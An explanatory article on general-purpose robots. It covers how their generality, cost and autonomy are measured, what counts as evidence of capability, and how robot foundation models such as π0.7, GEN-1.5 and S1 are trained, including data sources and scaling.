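# General-purpose robots: their range of tasks, price and independence, and what these mean for automating physical work

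## What a general-purpose robot is and how its progress is measured

A general-purpose robot is a machine meant to do many different kinds of physical work with the same body and software. One unit might pack boxes in the morning and fold towels in the afternoon without being rebuilt or reprogrammed. Most such robots are humanoids, with a human-like upper body on legs or a wheeled base, but a pair of arms fixed to a bench can also qualify. The leading ones run on robot foundation models, which are large neural networks that learn from broad data to control robots on many tasks. One common type, the vision-language-action model, turns camera images and instructions into movements.

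About five million industrial robots were operating worldwide in 2025, according to International Federation of Robotics figures reported in Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. ISO's international standard *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) defines an industrial robot as a "reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" with at least three programmable axes. Such a robot is multipurpose only in the sense that an engineer can reprogram it for another job, and it repeats the same job until someone does.

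*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research group Epoch AI, uses an arm that welds the same joint on one car frame after another as its example of an ordinary industrial robot. A fixture holds every frame in the same position, so the arm can replay a stored path without looking for the joint. A fence surrounds the arm, partly because it would keep moving if a person stepped in the way, and partly to keep out anything that might shift the parts. This preparation costs money. *Robotics Levels of Autonomy* (Knuhtsen, Patel and colleagues, 2025) estimates that when a car plant fits a new, one-of-a-kind welding line into an existing building, integration costs four to six times the price of the robots. For standardized lines, it costs closer to 70% of the robots' price.

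Suppose a robot has to be able to clear any table. One glass may be half full, a plate may be hidden under a napkin, and the dishwasher may be nearly full. An engineer cannot program the robot's movements in advance, because every table is different. The robot has to work out from its cameras what to grip, where and how hard, and try again when something slips. A general-purpose robot can cope with conditions that nobody arranged for it. This ability does not make it faster, stronger or more precise, so a scripted arm is still better at making the same weld a thousand times a day.

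### Generality, price and autonomy

Generality is the range of tasks, objects, places and robot bodies that a system can handle without much new training. A robot that generalizes over objects can fold a towel unlike any in its training data, and one that generalizes over places can do so in an unfamiliar house. A robot that generalizes over tasks can also hang up a coat without having been taught to. A model that generalizes over bodies can control a different arm with a different hand. Roboticists call this transfer, and a system can be good at one form of it and poor at another. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) reported on a visit to a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse where a robot took boxes off shelves quite competently, but its maker, Galbot, had to train it on each new item stocked. Galbot said this took about five minutes per item.

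In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) define generalization precisely. They start from a base task, such as "put carrot on plate", and change one thing at a time. A change is visual if it alters what the cameras show at the start, semantic if it alters the instruction, and behavioral if it alters the movements an expert would make. A new tablecloth is a purely visual change. Asking for "the orange object" instead of the carrot is purely semantic, since the right movement stays the same. Replacing the carrot with a zucchini is all three. Gao and colleagues identify 22 kinds of change and tested 14 of them in more than 1,600 trials on real robots. Open-source vision-language-action models often struggled with semantic changes, even though their developers had trained them on internet-scale text. Gao and colleagues also call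 the measurement of generalization the "Wild West" of robotics, because each team picks its own changes to test. A claim that a robot "generalizes" is therefore uninformative unless it specifies what changed between training and testing.

Price looks like the easy measure. The unit price is what a buyer pays for one robot, and it leaves out installation, software, repair and supervision. Historically it has been well under half of what it costs to put a robot to work, according to Understanding AI. The figure that matters for automation is the cost per human-equivalent hour, the full cost of getting from a robot the work that a person does in one hour:

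cost per human-equivalent hour = (hourly cost of the robot + hourly cost of human help) ÷ (robot's hourly output as a share of a person's)

Even a robot that costs nothing to buy can be more expensive than the worker it replaces. If it works at half a person's speed while an operator steers it full time, each human-equivalent hour costs two hours of the operator's wages. The robot then saves money only if the operator earns less than half as much as the worker. Operators in low-wage countries could meet that condition, and some companies already pay workers in such countries to oversee small fleets of semi-autonomous delivery vehicles, according to a feature on general-purpose robots in Hindustan Times.

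Autonomy is the share of working time, or of tasks, that a robot completes without a person controlling or rescuing it. A robot can have a high success rate with little autonomy. In October 2024, Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, served drinks at a company event, apparently while people controlled it from a distance (teleoperation). Its success rate that evening would have looked respectable, but it would have measured the performance of the hardware and the operators, not the robot's autonomy. ISO defines autonomy as performing intended tasks "without human intervention" and classifies a teleoperated manipulator as a "robotic device" rather than a robot.

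Most cases are less clear-cut than the drinks. A company that packs orders with robots running on models from Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco developer, says the newest version has brought higher success rates and "less fatigue for our remote intervention team". This is progress, but it also shows that people still step in. The company would have to count the interventions to know how much of the output depends on human help.

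Developers can improve any of these measures by accepting a worse result on another, so judging a robot by a single number is misleading. The American company 1X advertises its home humanoid, NEO, for $20,000, or $499 a month, which is a low price for a humanoid. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes an early press trial in which NEO needed over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled all of those movements. 1X is open about this and offers human control as a feature called Expert Mode. If the robot has not learned a job, the owner can book a session in which an employee steers it.

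Dyna Robotics instead focused on a narrower task. In the company's own test, a pair of arms running its DYNA-1 model folded more than 700 napkins in 24 hours with over 99.4% success and no human intervention, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. The test did not show whether the arms could do other tasks, such as clearing a table.

A third effort, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), focused on the range of tasks a robot can do. The company took household challenges devised by the roboticist Benjie Holson, such as using a key, washing a greasy pan and turning a sock inside out, and trained its general model further on each one, mostly with under nine hours of data per task. The robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average. Their range is a little narrower than it looks, since every task needed its own round of training. None of the three systems could replace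 a hotel housekeeper, although each is ahead of the other two in some respect.

Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a research firm, use one scale instead of three measures. They sort robots into five levels by what has become commercially viable: scripted motion (Level 0), picking and placing varied items (Level 1), moving about in the open world (Level 2), low-skill manipulation such as cooking from prepared ingredients or folding laundry (Level 3), and delicate work that depends on force, such as driving a screw on the correct threads (Level 4). In mid-2025 they put Level 3 in early pilots and Level 4 in research. The scale is useful for tracking the order in which abilities reach the market. Although it is called a scale of autonomy, a robot's level does not show how much human help it gets, since they consider oversight by a remote operator "currently a must" even at Level 3.

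### Why handling objects is harder than moving about

On that scale, walking across a building site comes before folding a towel, though most people would guess the opposite order of difficulty. Robots at a Beijing competition in August 2026 ran 100 meters in under nine seconds, faster than any human has. But picking up a soda can may still be "very, very difficult", as Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told Understanding AI.

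Part of the explanation is that tasks differ in how much error they tolerate. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot crossing a room can be 10 centimeters off its line without consequence, while the same error in reaching for a wine glass means a missed grasp or a broken glass. The walking robot corrects itself on the next step, but the robot reaching for the glass may be unable to undo its mistake.

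Contact with objects makes a robot harder to control, because its control system has to predict how they will respond. In a dance, as the robotics executive Brian Machado told Understanding AI, "the floor doesn't do anything". But objects can slide, tip, bend or burst, and a pillow, a bag of chips and a glass of water need quite different grips. Cloth is particularly difficult because every fold changes its shape.

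This also limits how developers can train robots. A simulator can run a backflip an enormous number of times while a real robot makes a few attempts, and the result carries over because simulated floors and legs behave much like real ones. Simulators reproduce cloth, friction and squashed packaging less accurately. According to Hindustan Times, Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, describes a "blind gymnast" problem, in which a robot trained in simulation performs its routine superbly until an unexpected curb or small child interrupts it. Acrobatics therefore show good motors and balance but are weak evidence of usefulness.

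Roboticists disagree about how much of the remaining difficulty comes from robots' poor sense of touch. People can feel a grain of sand with their fingertips, and no robot hand comes close to that sensitivity. Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that robots which are "numb" in this sense can improve only so far. 1X has fitted NEO's hands with touch sensing and force control, which Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, considers impressive hardware that still needs reliable autonomy. Holson expected his key and peanut-butter tasks to require force sensing too, but then learned that Physical Intelligence's robots had none and used only camera images. He told Scientific American in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he had "wildly underestimated" what vision could do. This is strong evidence that robots can do such tasks without touch, but they succeeded in about half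 of their attempts, so it is still unclear whether they can become dependable without it.

### What counts as evidence

Doing a task once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years, and the public mostly sees robots do a task once. An edited video is the weakest evidence of what a robot can do. It can leave out failed takes and a human operator, and developers often speed up the footage, sometimes tenfold. At best, it shows that the hardware can make the movement.

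An uncut video is better evidence, because viewers can time the robot and count its mistakes. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoids, released an hour-long uncut video of one of its robots sorting packages on a conveyor belt. From it, Rivière and Denain could see that the robot occasionally struggled but recovered, and that it was about four times slower than an average worker. However, the company still chose which hour to show and which belt and packages to use.

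Measured trials judge a robot by a set rule instead of a selected hour of work, and Figure's test of its Helix 2.5 model in September 2026 is a fairly careful example. The robot tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes where the company had collected no data. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that Figure fixed the scoring beforehand, gave no credit for partly finished tasks and counted any human intervention for safety as a failure, so the success rate also partly reflects autonomy. A towel passed only if its four corners lay within about an inch of one another after at most three minutes. The success rate was 56%, and Леви's column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, gives the raw count as 237 successes in 420 attempts. With that many attempts, chance alone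 would move the rate by about five percentage points either way, and by more if some homes were much harder than others.

Many robot trials are far smaller. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), a guide to good testing, gives an example in which two control programs each tried 20 times to put an energy bar on a tray. The person scoring the runs did not know which program was which and had not helped train either. The runs still did not show which program was better. The results also depend heavily on how success is defined. The testers did not count bumping into other items as a failure, but a restaurant might.

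Even in a careful trial, a seller testing its own robot chooses the tasks and decides whether to publish the results. Independent trials avoid this problem but are rare, because each attempt occupies a real robot and someone has to put the objects back afterwards. RoboArena, a community-run service, divides the work among volunteers, who compare two control programs at a time, and uses the results to rank the programs much as chess players are ranked, according to It Can Think's *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?*. The ranking shows buyers which programs do better than others, but not how often the best one fails. It can also be manipulated. Some teams volunteered as evaluators and then often left their assigned comparisons unfinished, according to It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*.

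Paid work over months is the hardest test to pass by luck or by choosing the best runs, because the customer also sees the days when the robot does badly. Rivière and Denain report that Dyna's robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and that 99% of the towels passed the quality check. This record makes the company's 24-hour napkin run far more believable. Sales figures are not evidence of this kind, because over 60% of robot shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research, according to the research firm Counterpoint.

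Records of paid work are also biased, because customers hire robots for jobs that robots already do well, in places that can be adapted to them. In a ten-month pilot at BMW's plant in South Carolina, a Figure humanoid moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours, roughly 72 an hour, and BMW added safety barriers and partitions for it. Those totals are evidence of endurance at one station. Evidence about unfamiliar rooms and objects has to come from trials like the one in the 30 homes, which the seller ran and in which the robot failed 44% of the time.

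## How one model learns to control robots on many tasks

The developer of a robot foundation model trains one network for many jobs and changes the instruction for each, rather than writing separate programs. Physical Intelligence's π0.7, a vision-language-action model from April 2026, is a useful example because the company has described its design in detail. Ai, Amin and colleagues report in *π0.7* that the same model can fold shirts, make espresso and replace a trash bag without separate training for each task. Physical Intelligence had named no newer model by October 2026, when it began letting customers fine-tune its models for their own robots.

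### From camera images to movements

When a two-armed robot has to peel a cucumber, π0.7 receives images from up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, and a few frames from the previous seconds. It also receives the position of every joint and a written instruction, such as "peel vegetables".

A vision-language model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) processes these inputs first. Physical Intelligence built this model, which it calls the backbone, from Gemma 3, an open Google model that could already connect words with images. The backbone therefore did not have to learn from the robot recordings what a peeler looks like. A smaller network of 860 million parameters, the action expert, then turns the backbone's output into movements.

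The model outputs an action chunk, a list of the next 50 commands for the joints and grippers. Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so a chunk covers one second. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 commands before it switches to a new chunk based on newer images. If the cucumber rolls away, the robot can adjust in about half a second. Computing a chunk takes 38 to 127 milliseconds on an Nvidia H100, a data-center chip, and the robot keeps moving meanwhile.

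The model learns by imitating recordings. Each training example consists of one moment in a recording and the movements that followed it. Training adjusts the parameters to maximize

E[log π(a | o, C)]

where a is the recorded action chunk, o is the recent camera images and joint positions, and C is the context, which includes the instruction. The term π(a | o, C) is the probability that the model gives to those movements in that situation, and E means the average over all the recordings. Maximizing the expression makes the recorded movements as probable as possible.

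Probabilities are useful here because most tasks have several good solutions. If half of the recordings show a hand passing a glass on the left and half show it passing on the right, the average movement goes straight into the glass. Physical Intelligence avoids such averages by training the action expert with a technique called flow matching. Software mixes a recorded chunk with random numbers, or noise, and the action expert learns to predict the difference between the two. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, give the error to be minimized for the company's previous model. Leaving out a weighting factor, it is

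‖(noise − recorded movements) − prediction‖²

When the robot is working, the action expert starts from pure noise and corrects it in five steps into a usable movement. Depending on the noise, the movement may pass the glass on the left or the right. Flow matching raises an approximate lower bound on the probability in the first formula, which serves the same purpose as raising the exact probability, though it does not yield that value.

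### How labels make poor recordings useful

A model that imitates its recordings also imitates their mistakes. Developers therefore often discard slow or clumsy recordings, which is laborious and wastes data that cost a lot to collect. For π0.7, Physical Intelligence instead kept these recordings and labeled them. The company considers this training recipe more important than the network's architecture, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

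People give each labeled recording a quality score from 1 to 5 and mark any stretch in which the robot made a mistake, such as missing a grasp. The recording's length serves as a third label. A recording of a badly folded shirt is labeled quality 1 or 2, so the model can learn from it how cloth behaves without treating it as the right way to fold. When the robot is working, the software always requests quality 5, no mistakes, and a speed that only about the fastest 15% of recordings of that task reached.

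π0.7 can also receive two kinds of guidance about the next step. One is a short instruction, such as "open the fridge door" as part of "clean the kitchen". A person can give these instructions aloud, or a second model can generate them. After a person has talked the robot through an unfamiliar task, the company can train the second model on what the person said, and the robot can then attempt the task alone. Nobody has to steer its arms to record new movements.

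The other kind of guidance is a generated picture of the next goal. An instruction to open the fridge doesn't specify how the gripper should hold the handle, but a picture can show it. A separate image model with 14 billion parameters generates one picture for each of up to three cameras and replaces them at least every four seconds. Because this model was trained on images and video from the web, it can depict situations that are missing from the robot recordings. Generating each set of pictures takes 1.25 seconds on four H100 chips. Physical Intelligence randomly left out parts of this guidance during training, so π0.7 can also work without it.

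The company tested which of these additions matter by removing one part and training the model again. Without the labels for speed, quality and mistakes, π0.7 did worse at all four tasks tested: folding simple laundry, folding a button-up shirt, making espresso and building boxes. The difference was largest in throughput, the number of successful completions per hour.

A second experiment tested more directly whether the labels make poor recordings useful. The company ranked its recordings of T-shirt and shorts folding by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100%, both with and without labels. Adding the worse recordings could make the robot worse when there were no labels, but with labels the robot kept improving even as the average quality of its data fell. This is good evidence for the method, although the experiment covered only one kind of task and the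 company tested its own model.

The goal pictures helped less consistently. In one test, they were critical to a robot's success in moving food from the microwave to the fridge, because its recordings showed only the reverse. They made little difference on short new tasks, such as wiping a pair of headphones.

In another ablation, Physical Intelligence trained one model without the 20% of its robot data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%. Both models had the same amount of data, but the one without the most varied tasks did much worse at short tasks that were new to it. Recording more hours of the same few jobs would therefore improve a model's generality less than recording as many hours of varied jobs.

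The company also trained a version of π0.7 without the recordings from tests of its earlier models, and this version did worse on the same four tasks. Some of those recordings came from specialist models that had already practiced these tasks. π0.7 roughly matches the specialists, but it learned part of its skill from them, so the company had to train them first.

### Learning from practice

The specialists were versions of π∗0.6, which Physical Intelligence released in November 2025. Imitation alone can at best make a robot as good as the people who recorded the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves from the results of its own attempts, can make it better than they are. Amin and colleagues call their version Recap.

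The robot first attempts the task many times. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and an operator sometimes takes over to correct a serious mistake. A second network, the value function, then learns to estimate from the camera images how many steps remain until the task is done. Every step costs one point, and a failure costs a large penalty. From these estimates, the software calculates the "advantage" of each movement:

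advantage = points over the next N steps + estimated value afterwards − estimated value before

For example, suppose the value function estimates that 200 steps remain before a shirt is folded. Fifty steps later, it estimates that 120 remain. The robot has done 80 steps' worth of work in 50, so the advantage is 80 − 50 = 30. If the advantage is above a threshold for that task, the movement gets the label "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". An operator's corrections always get the positive label. The model trains on all the attempts with these labels, and when the robot is working, the software requests movements with the positive label.

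Practice more than doubled throughput for the button-up shirt and for espresso, and roughly halved the failures, compared with the same model fine-tuned only on demonstrations. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts were enough to raise throughput by 50% without any human corrections. Box building needed more attempts, with each round including 600 by the robot alone and 360 with an operator ready to step in. Its throughput fell after the first round, then doubled after the second.

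People still had to judge the attempts, correct the robot and put the objects back. The method mostly picks the better movements from those the robot already makes or an operator shows it, and does little to search for new ways of doing a task. It therefore works best when the robot already behaves sensibly.

### Where the recordings come from

Developers have to produce the first recordings of robot movements themselves. Language models could learn from text that people had already written for other reasons, but no comparable stock of robot movements existed.

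Teleoperation provides the most directly usable data, because it records the robot's own camera images and the exact commands that moved it. It is also expensive, since every hour of data requires an hour of both a robot's and an operator's time. Hindustan Times describes a 3,000-square-meter "data factory" that AgiBot, a robot maker in Shanghai, opened in 2024. People there steer robots through tasks in purpose-built rooms, including a mock convenience store. Operators also work slowly, because they cannot feel what the robot touches and the controls lag, so a model that imitates their movements learns to be slow too.

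Recording people at work is cheaper because it does not require a robot. Asimov, a San Francisco startup, pays people to wear sensors during their working day. It also runs a cleaning company whose cleaners wear the sensors. The first three-hour clean is free and later visits start at $10 an hour, presumably because Asimov gains less from recording the same home again.

The robotics company Generalist AI has taken this approach furthest. Its *GEN-1*, from April 2026, describes a model pretrained on more than half a million hours of data from low-cost devices worn by people, with no robot recordings. About one hour of robot data per task was then enough to adapt the model to both the robot and the job. In the company's tests of servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones, average success was 19% without pretraining, 64% with the earlier GEN-0 and 99% with GEN-1. The rise from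 19% to 64% is good evidence that recordings of people help robots, but the further rise to 99% is harder to interpret because GEN-1 also used reinforcement learning and other new techniques.

Data collected from people is less useful because a person's body differs from a robot's. Generalist reduces the difference by having people work with handheld grippers, but with video of bare hands, the model has a larger difference to overcome. *UniWAM* (2026) compares models trained on between 250 and 5,000 hours of robot data, with and without an equal amount of first-person human video. When the datasets were small, adding the human video made the robot perform worse. Adding human video therefore favors developers who already have a lot of data.

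Simulation is the cheapest way to produce large numbers of attempts, but robots trained in it can fail when something unexpected happens, as in Jim Fan's "blind gymnast" problem. Engineers can add random obstacles to the simulation, but only kinds they have thought of. Developers long used simulation mainly for walking and other movement, but Docca (2026) writes for Nvidia in *Practice Makes Precise* that researchers now use it to teach robots to align gears, connect cables and assemble small parts. Nvidia sells simulation tools, so results from real factories would be more convincing.

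World models may reduce the need to build each simulation by hand. A world model learns, largely from video, to predict how a scene will change, and it can generate scenes for a robot to practice in. The image model that draws π0.7's goals applies the same idea on a small scale. Nvidia offers its Cosmos 3 model as a replacement for costly real-world data collection, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Ships the Foundation Model Physical AI Has Been Waiting For* (2026). But world models are unreliable in situations unlike those in their training data, so people still have to record unusual cases.

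Robots that are already at work could eventually supply much of this data. One Californian robotics executive estimates that a fleet of 10,000 could record data much faster than people upload videos to YouTube, Hindustan Times reports. A company can build such a fleet only if customers want the robots before the fleet's data has improved them, so companies that already sell many robots, or can afford to operate them remotely at first, have an advantage.

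### What more data and computing power achieve

Collecting data on this scale is easier to justify if developers can predict how much it will help. In November 2025, Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported that they can. The company pretrained models on different amounts of data, up to 270,000 hours, and then trained each one further on 16 sets of tasks. The error in predicting the next movement followed a power law:

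L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

Here L is the error, D is the amount of pretraining data, and D_c and α are constants that the company fitted to its results. Under this law, every doubling of the data reduces the error by the same percentage. Models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving as the data grew, while those with 7 billion kept improving.

A lower prediction error does not guarantee a better robot. Developers measure the error on recordings, where one bad prediction has no effect on the next image. A real robot that pushes a cup out of place has to deal with the cup in its new position, so small errors can add up. Generalist AI therefore also tested its models on real robots, using evaluators who did not know which model they were judging, and models with more pretraining succeeded more often. *EgoScale* (2026) likewise found that more first-person recordings of people both reduced prediction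 error and improved real robots' performance. Still, *Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that researchers have not yet established a dependable link between prediction error and performance. Each team has tested mainly its own models and tasks, so one company's trend is a poor basis for predicting another's progress.

Experiments that measure success directly also show gains from more data, but even modest gains can require much more of it. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports that success rates kept rising as real robot data increased from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) tests skills on tasks outside the training data. On a robot for which the developers had little data, success rose from 13.4% with 300 hours of training data to 31.1% with 30,000. Success was still rising at that point, but a hundred times as much data had only slightly more than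 doubled it, and some of the gain may have come from the extra computing used with the larger datasets. At that pace, adding data without improving the methods would be a very slow way to make robots dependable on new tasks.

Results from Generalist AI's newer model, GEN-1.5, suggest that the limit is still some way off. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026, reports that prediction error was still falling after more than eight months of continuous pretraining. But the company changed the model's architecture and training methods during those months, so it is unclear how far the error would have fallen with more data and computing power alone.

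Robot models have also been trained with less computation than other AI. Epoch AI estimated that in August 2025 the largest manipulation models typically used about 1% as much as the largest models in other fields, based on one trend fitted to 14 leading manipulation models and another fitted to the largest AI models in general. The estimate includes the computation used to train any language or vision model on which a robot model was built. Training specifically for robots used much less. The largest such effort that Epoch AI identified, for Nvidia's GR00T-N1.5, took about 10²³ arithmetic operations, roughly a five-thousandth of the total for xAI's language model Grok 4.

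It is unclear whether newer models have narrowed this gap. π0.7 is still small, with about 5 billion parameters, but Epoch AI's method would also count the computing power used to train Gemma 3 and probably the image model that generates pictures of its goals. Generalist used more computing power for GEN-1 than for GEN-0 but gives no figures for these models or GEN-1.5. The 1% is therefore an estimate for mid-2025, and it leaves out some models, including Google's Gemini Robotics, because Epoch AI could not estimate their training computing power well enough.

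Epoch AI doubts that robot developers lack access to chips, since many of the strongest manipulation models come from companies that also train far larger models of other kinds. It thinks a shortage of robot data, and perhaps the limits of the hardware, keep developers from using more computing power effectively. Generalist said in its GEN-0 announcement that robotics was "no longer limited by data", and it was then adding more than 10,000 hours of data a week. Its own results show that more data would still help, so the shortage has eased but not ended. If cheap recordings of people end it, companies that already own the chips could quickly train much larger robot models, and progress could be faster than the past few years would suggest.

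## What range of tasks robots can do

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain rated how well robots could do 14 tasks, from delivering food to assembling furniture. For each task they looked for the best robot of any shape, whether a humanoid, a fixed arm, a wheeled cart or a drone, and rated what it could do without a person controlling it. They used five grades:

| Grade | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
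| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially and meet the field's standards of safety and quality | Picking and placing items of varying weight and fragility; inspecting and monitoring underwater |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do the task in the real world, but in few places or with a narrow scope | Delivering food; transporting a person through a large building |
| Validated in lab | Robots have shown most of the necessary skills fairly reliably in controlled settings | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
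| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Early research | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

All three tasks that mainly involve moving around are in the top two grades. Picking and placing is the only one of the 11 object-handling tasks in those grades. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that moves goods in and out of storage, can handle a bottle or a bag of Skittles. The goods vary, but the job stays the same and Amazon can design the work area around the arm.

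The ratings are strict because they require a robot to do the whole task. Cleaning a kitchen means loading the dishwasher, putting clean items away and wiping the surfaces. Figure's robot had loaded a dishwasher, added detergent and started it, though it did not handle cutlery. Physical Intelligence's robots had wiped counters and put utensils in drawers. No robot had done all three. In the best demonstration of furniture assembly, a robot at Berkeley positioned planks while a person drove all the screws, and the last plank had special handles for the robot to grip.

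A task's grade also depends on how Rivière and Denain defined the task. Cooking is in the bottom grade even though robots had already made omelets and cooked shrimp, partly because the definition requires that a robot that can make one kind of sandwich be able to learn another from fewer than ten demonstrations. Laundry has an easier definition, which excludes anything a robot would have to unbutton before folding.

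Rivière and Denain consider transfer to new objects and settings the main bottleneck. Robots had put earphones in their case and unlocked a door, but there was no evidence that they could do the same with other earphones or another lock. A robot arm that does one narrow job can pay for itself in a warehouse, but few people need a robot that can open only one particular door. Of the household tasks, only laundry and tidying had good evidence that robots could handle unfamiliar homes and objects.

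### Unfamiliar homes, robots and appliances

The evidence for tidying came mainly from π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence. Robots running it put clothes in laundry baskets, put other things away and made beds in homes outside its training data, which covered about 104 homes. In a new home, it did almost as well as a comparison model trained in the test homes, so for tidying, training on many homes can largely make up for having no data from the home where the robot is used.

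However, the robots often failed on the first try. It may also be easier for a robot to work in a new home than to handle a familiar object in an unfamiliar state. Rivière and Denain point out that nobody had tested how robots handle a nearly full dishwasher or a plate with dried food on it.

Earlier models usually needed fine-tuning before they could do a difficult task well, but π0.7 needs it much less. It roughly matched the specialist models that it partly learned from, and it folded button-up shirts and built boxes faster than they did. It also came close to fine-tuned models on each of six other tasks: making a peanut butter sandwich, turning a shirt right side out, driving through a self-closing door, slicing a zucchini, peeling fruit and vegetables, and replacing a trash bag. All of these tasks were in its training data, so the results show that one model can have many skills, but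 not whether it can learn new ones.

The company also tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that the model had never encountered. People gave it sequences of three to six instructions, such as to move items or clean up a spill, and it followed many more of them correctly than π0.5 and π0.6 did. It could also do some short tasks for which the company had collected no robot data, including pressing down the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker and spinning a desk fan.

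In a harder test, Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model had to fold shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms, on which the company had never recorded the task. Most of its shirt-folding recordings came from a two-armed robot with shorter, much lighter arms. Human operators of that robot often tilt the gripper to hold the cloth against the table. On the UR5e, π0.7 did more than replay those movements, because it gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the way the UR5e arms sit over the table.

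The company compared how well π0.7 and ten of its most experienced operators could fold a shirt with the UR5e. The operators had spent an average of 375 hours steering robots but had never folded a shirt with this one. Each operator made three attempts without practice, starting with the shirt flat on the table. The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time, and π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time with the help of generated goal pictures.

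With about 30 human attempts, chance alone could move the operators' rate by some 14 percentage points either way, so the true rates may be further apart than the near-tie suggests. The operators would also presumably have improved with practice. Still, if the result holds for other tasks, developers could record delicate work on cheap robots that are easy to steer, then use the skill on industrial arms that can lift more.

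The robot's limits were clearer on longer tasks with unfamiliar appliances. Ai and colleagues report that when people just told it to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it made a few false starts and did only part of the job. It did much better when a person coached it through the steps, with instructions such as "open the air fryer". Earlier models did very poorly even with coaching, because they could not follow the unfamiliar instructions. The robot did about as well when a second model, trained to give the instructions, replaced the human coach.

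Coaching a robot is quicker than recording new movements, but the coach has to supply the plan. Someone who buys a different appliance may have to teach the robot again.

Across these tests, π0.7 succeeded in 60% to 80% of attempts at unfamiliar tasks or familiar tasks on an unfamiliar robot. Its success rate on tasks from its training data was often above 90%. The results on unfamiliar tasks and robots are a large improvement over robots that could do nothing without task-specific data, but a robot that fails one time in four would need a person nearby.

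### Learning from one demonstration

Some movements, such as pressing two Lego bricks together, are easier to show than to explain. In August 2026, two companies reported that their models could learn a task from a single demonstration.

A person can teach Generalist AI's GEN-1.5 model a task by doing it once with a pair of handheld grippers that record camera images and movements. The recording lasts 3 to 12 seconds and goes into the model's 30-second memory. The robot can attempt the task immediately, without any change to the model's parameters. The robot's success rate averaged 59% on ten short tasks, such as opening a zipper, twisting the lid off a jar and taking money out of a wallet.

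A little training raised this to 83%. Generalist used five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations, and adjusted the model's parameters only ten times. Adapting earlier robot models could take tens of thousands of adjustments. The ten adjustments changed the parameters by less than 0.15%, which suggests that the model already had most of the skill it needed and only had to learn which part of it to use.

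GEN-1.5 can also combine demonstrations. Given one recording of someone unzipping a pouch and another of someone taking money out of it, the robot did both in a row and added the movements in between. But Generalist describes the ten test tasks as simple, and skills from a single demonstration as more brittle than those from fine-tuning. Packing a whole suitcase would require many such actions in a row, and a robot with a 59% chance of succeeding at each one would soon fail.

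Skild AI's *Introducing S1* covers much longer tasks. S1 is a robot foundation model that turns a video of someone doing a task into movements for a robot. Skild showed it potting a plant, cooking a pancake, making pour-over coffee and assembling a kit, in runs of up to ten minutes. For the plant, the robot was working on its own within 11 minutes of staff starting to record their demonstration.

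To test how much the video helps, Skild trained two versions of the model on the same 100,000 hours of data with the same computing power, one taking its instructions as a video and the other as text. The video helped most on tasks absent from the training data, where the video version succeeded at 66% of steps on average and the text version at 9%. On familiar tasks, the video version's lead was moderate, and when both versions had trained on only 1,000 hours, the text version was ahead by 53% to 43%.

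The 66% is a success rate for steps, not for finished tasks. Whenever the robot failed at a step, a person put things right so that it could attempt the next one. Suppose a task has ten steps and the robot has a 66% chance at each, regardless of how the others went. Its chance of finishing without help is

0.66¹⁰ ≈ 1.6%

Real steps differ in difficulty, so the robot might finish easy tasks far more often than this. But Skild's long tasks have dozens of steps, and its videos of complete runs don't show how often they succeed. The figure also can't be compared with GEN-1.5's 59%, which is the success rate for whole but very short tasks.

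The text version needed about 380 teleoperated demonstrations to match S1's performance after one video. With 2,000 demonstrations, it reached 86% and outperformed S1. So a customer could start with a video and skip the first few hundred demonstrations, but would still have to collect data to get the best performance.

S1 does not need the scene to match the video exactly. In one video, a person waters a plant with a watering can, but the robot had only a cup of water, so it used that. S1 performed well when Skild moved the objects or replaced them with similar ones, but did much worse when the new layout forced it to use the opposite arm for half of its actions.

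### What has changed since the February ratings

These results are a good reason to raise Rivière and Denain's rating for cooking. They gave it the lowest grade partly because no robot had attempted to learn new recipes from a few demonstrations. S1 has since cooked a pancake and made coffee after one video each, so "significant limits in lab" now seems more accurate. A higher grade would be hard to justify, because the task requires the robot to make a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, and to prepare the ingredients itself.

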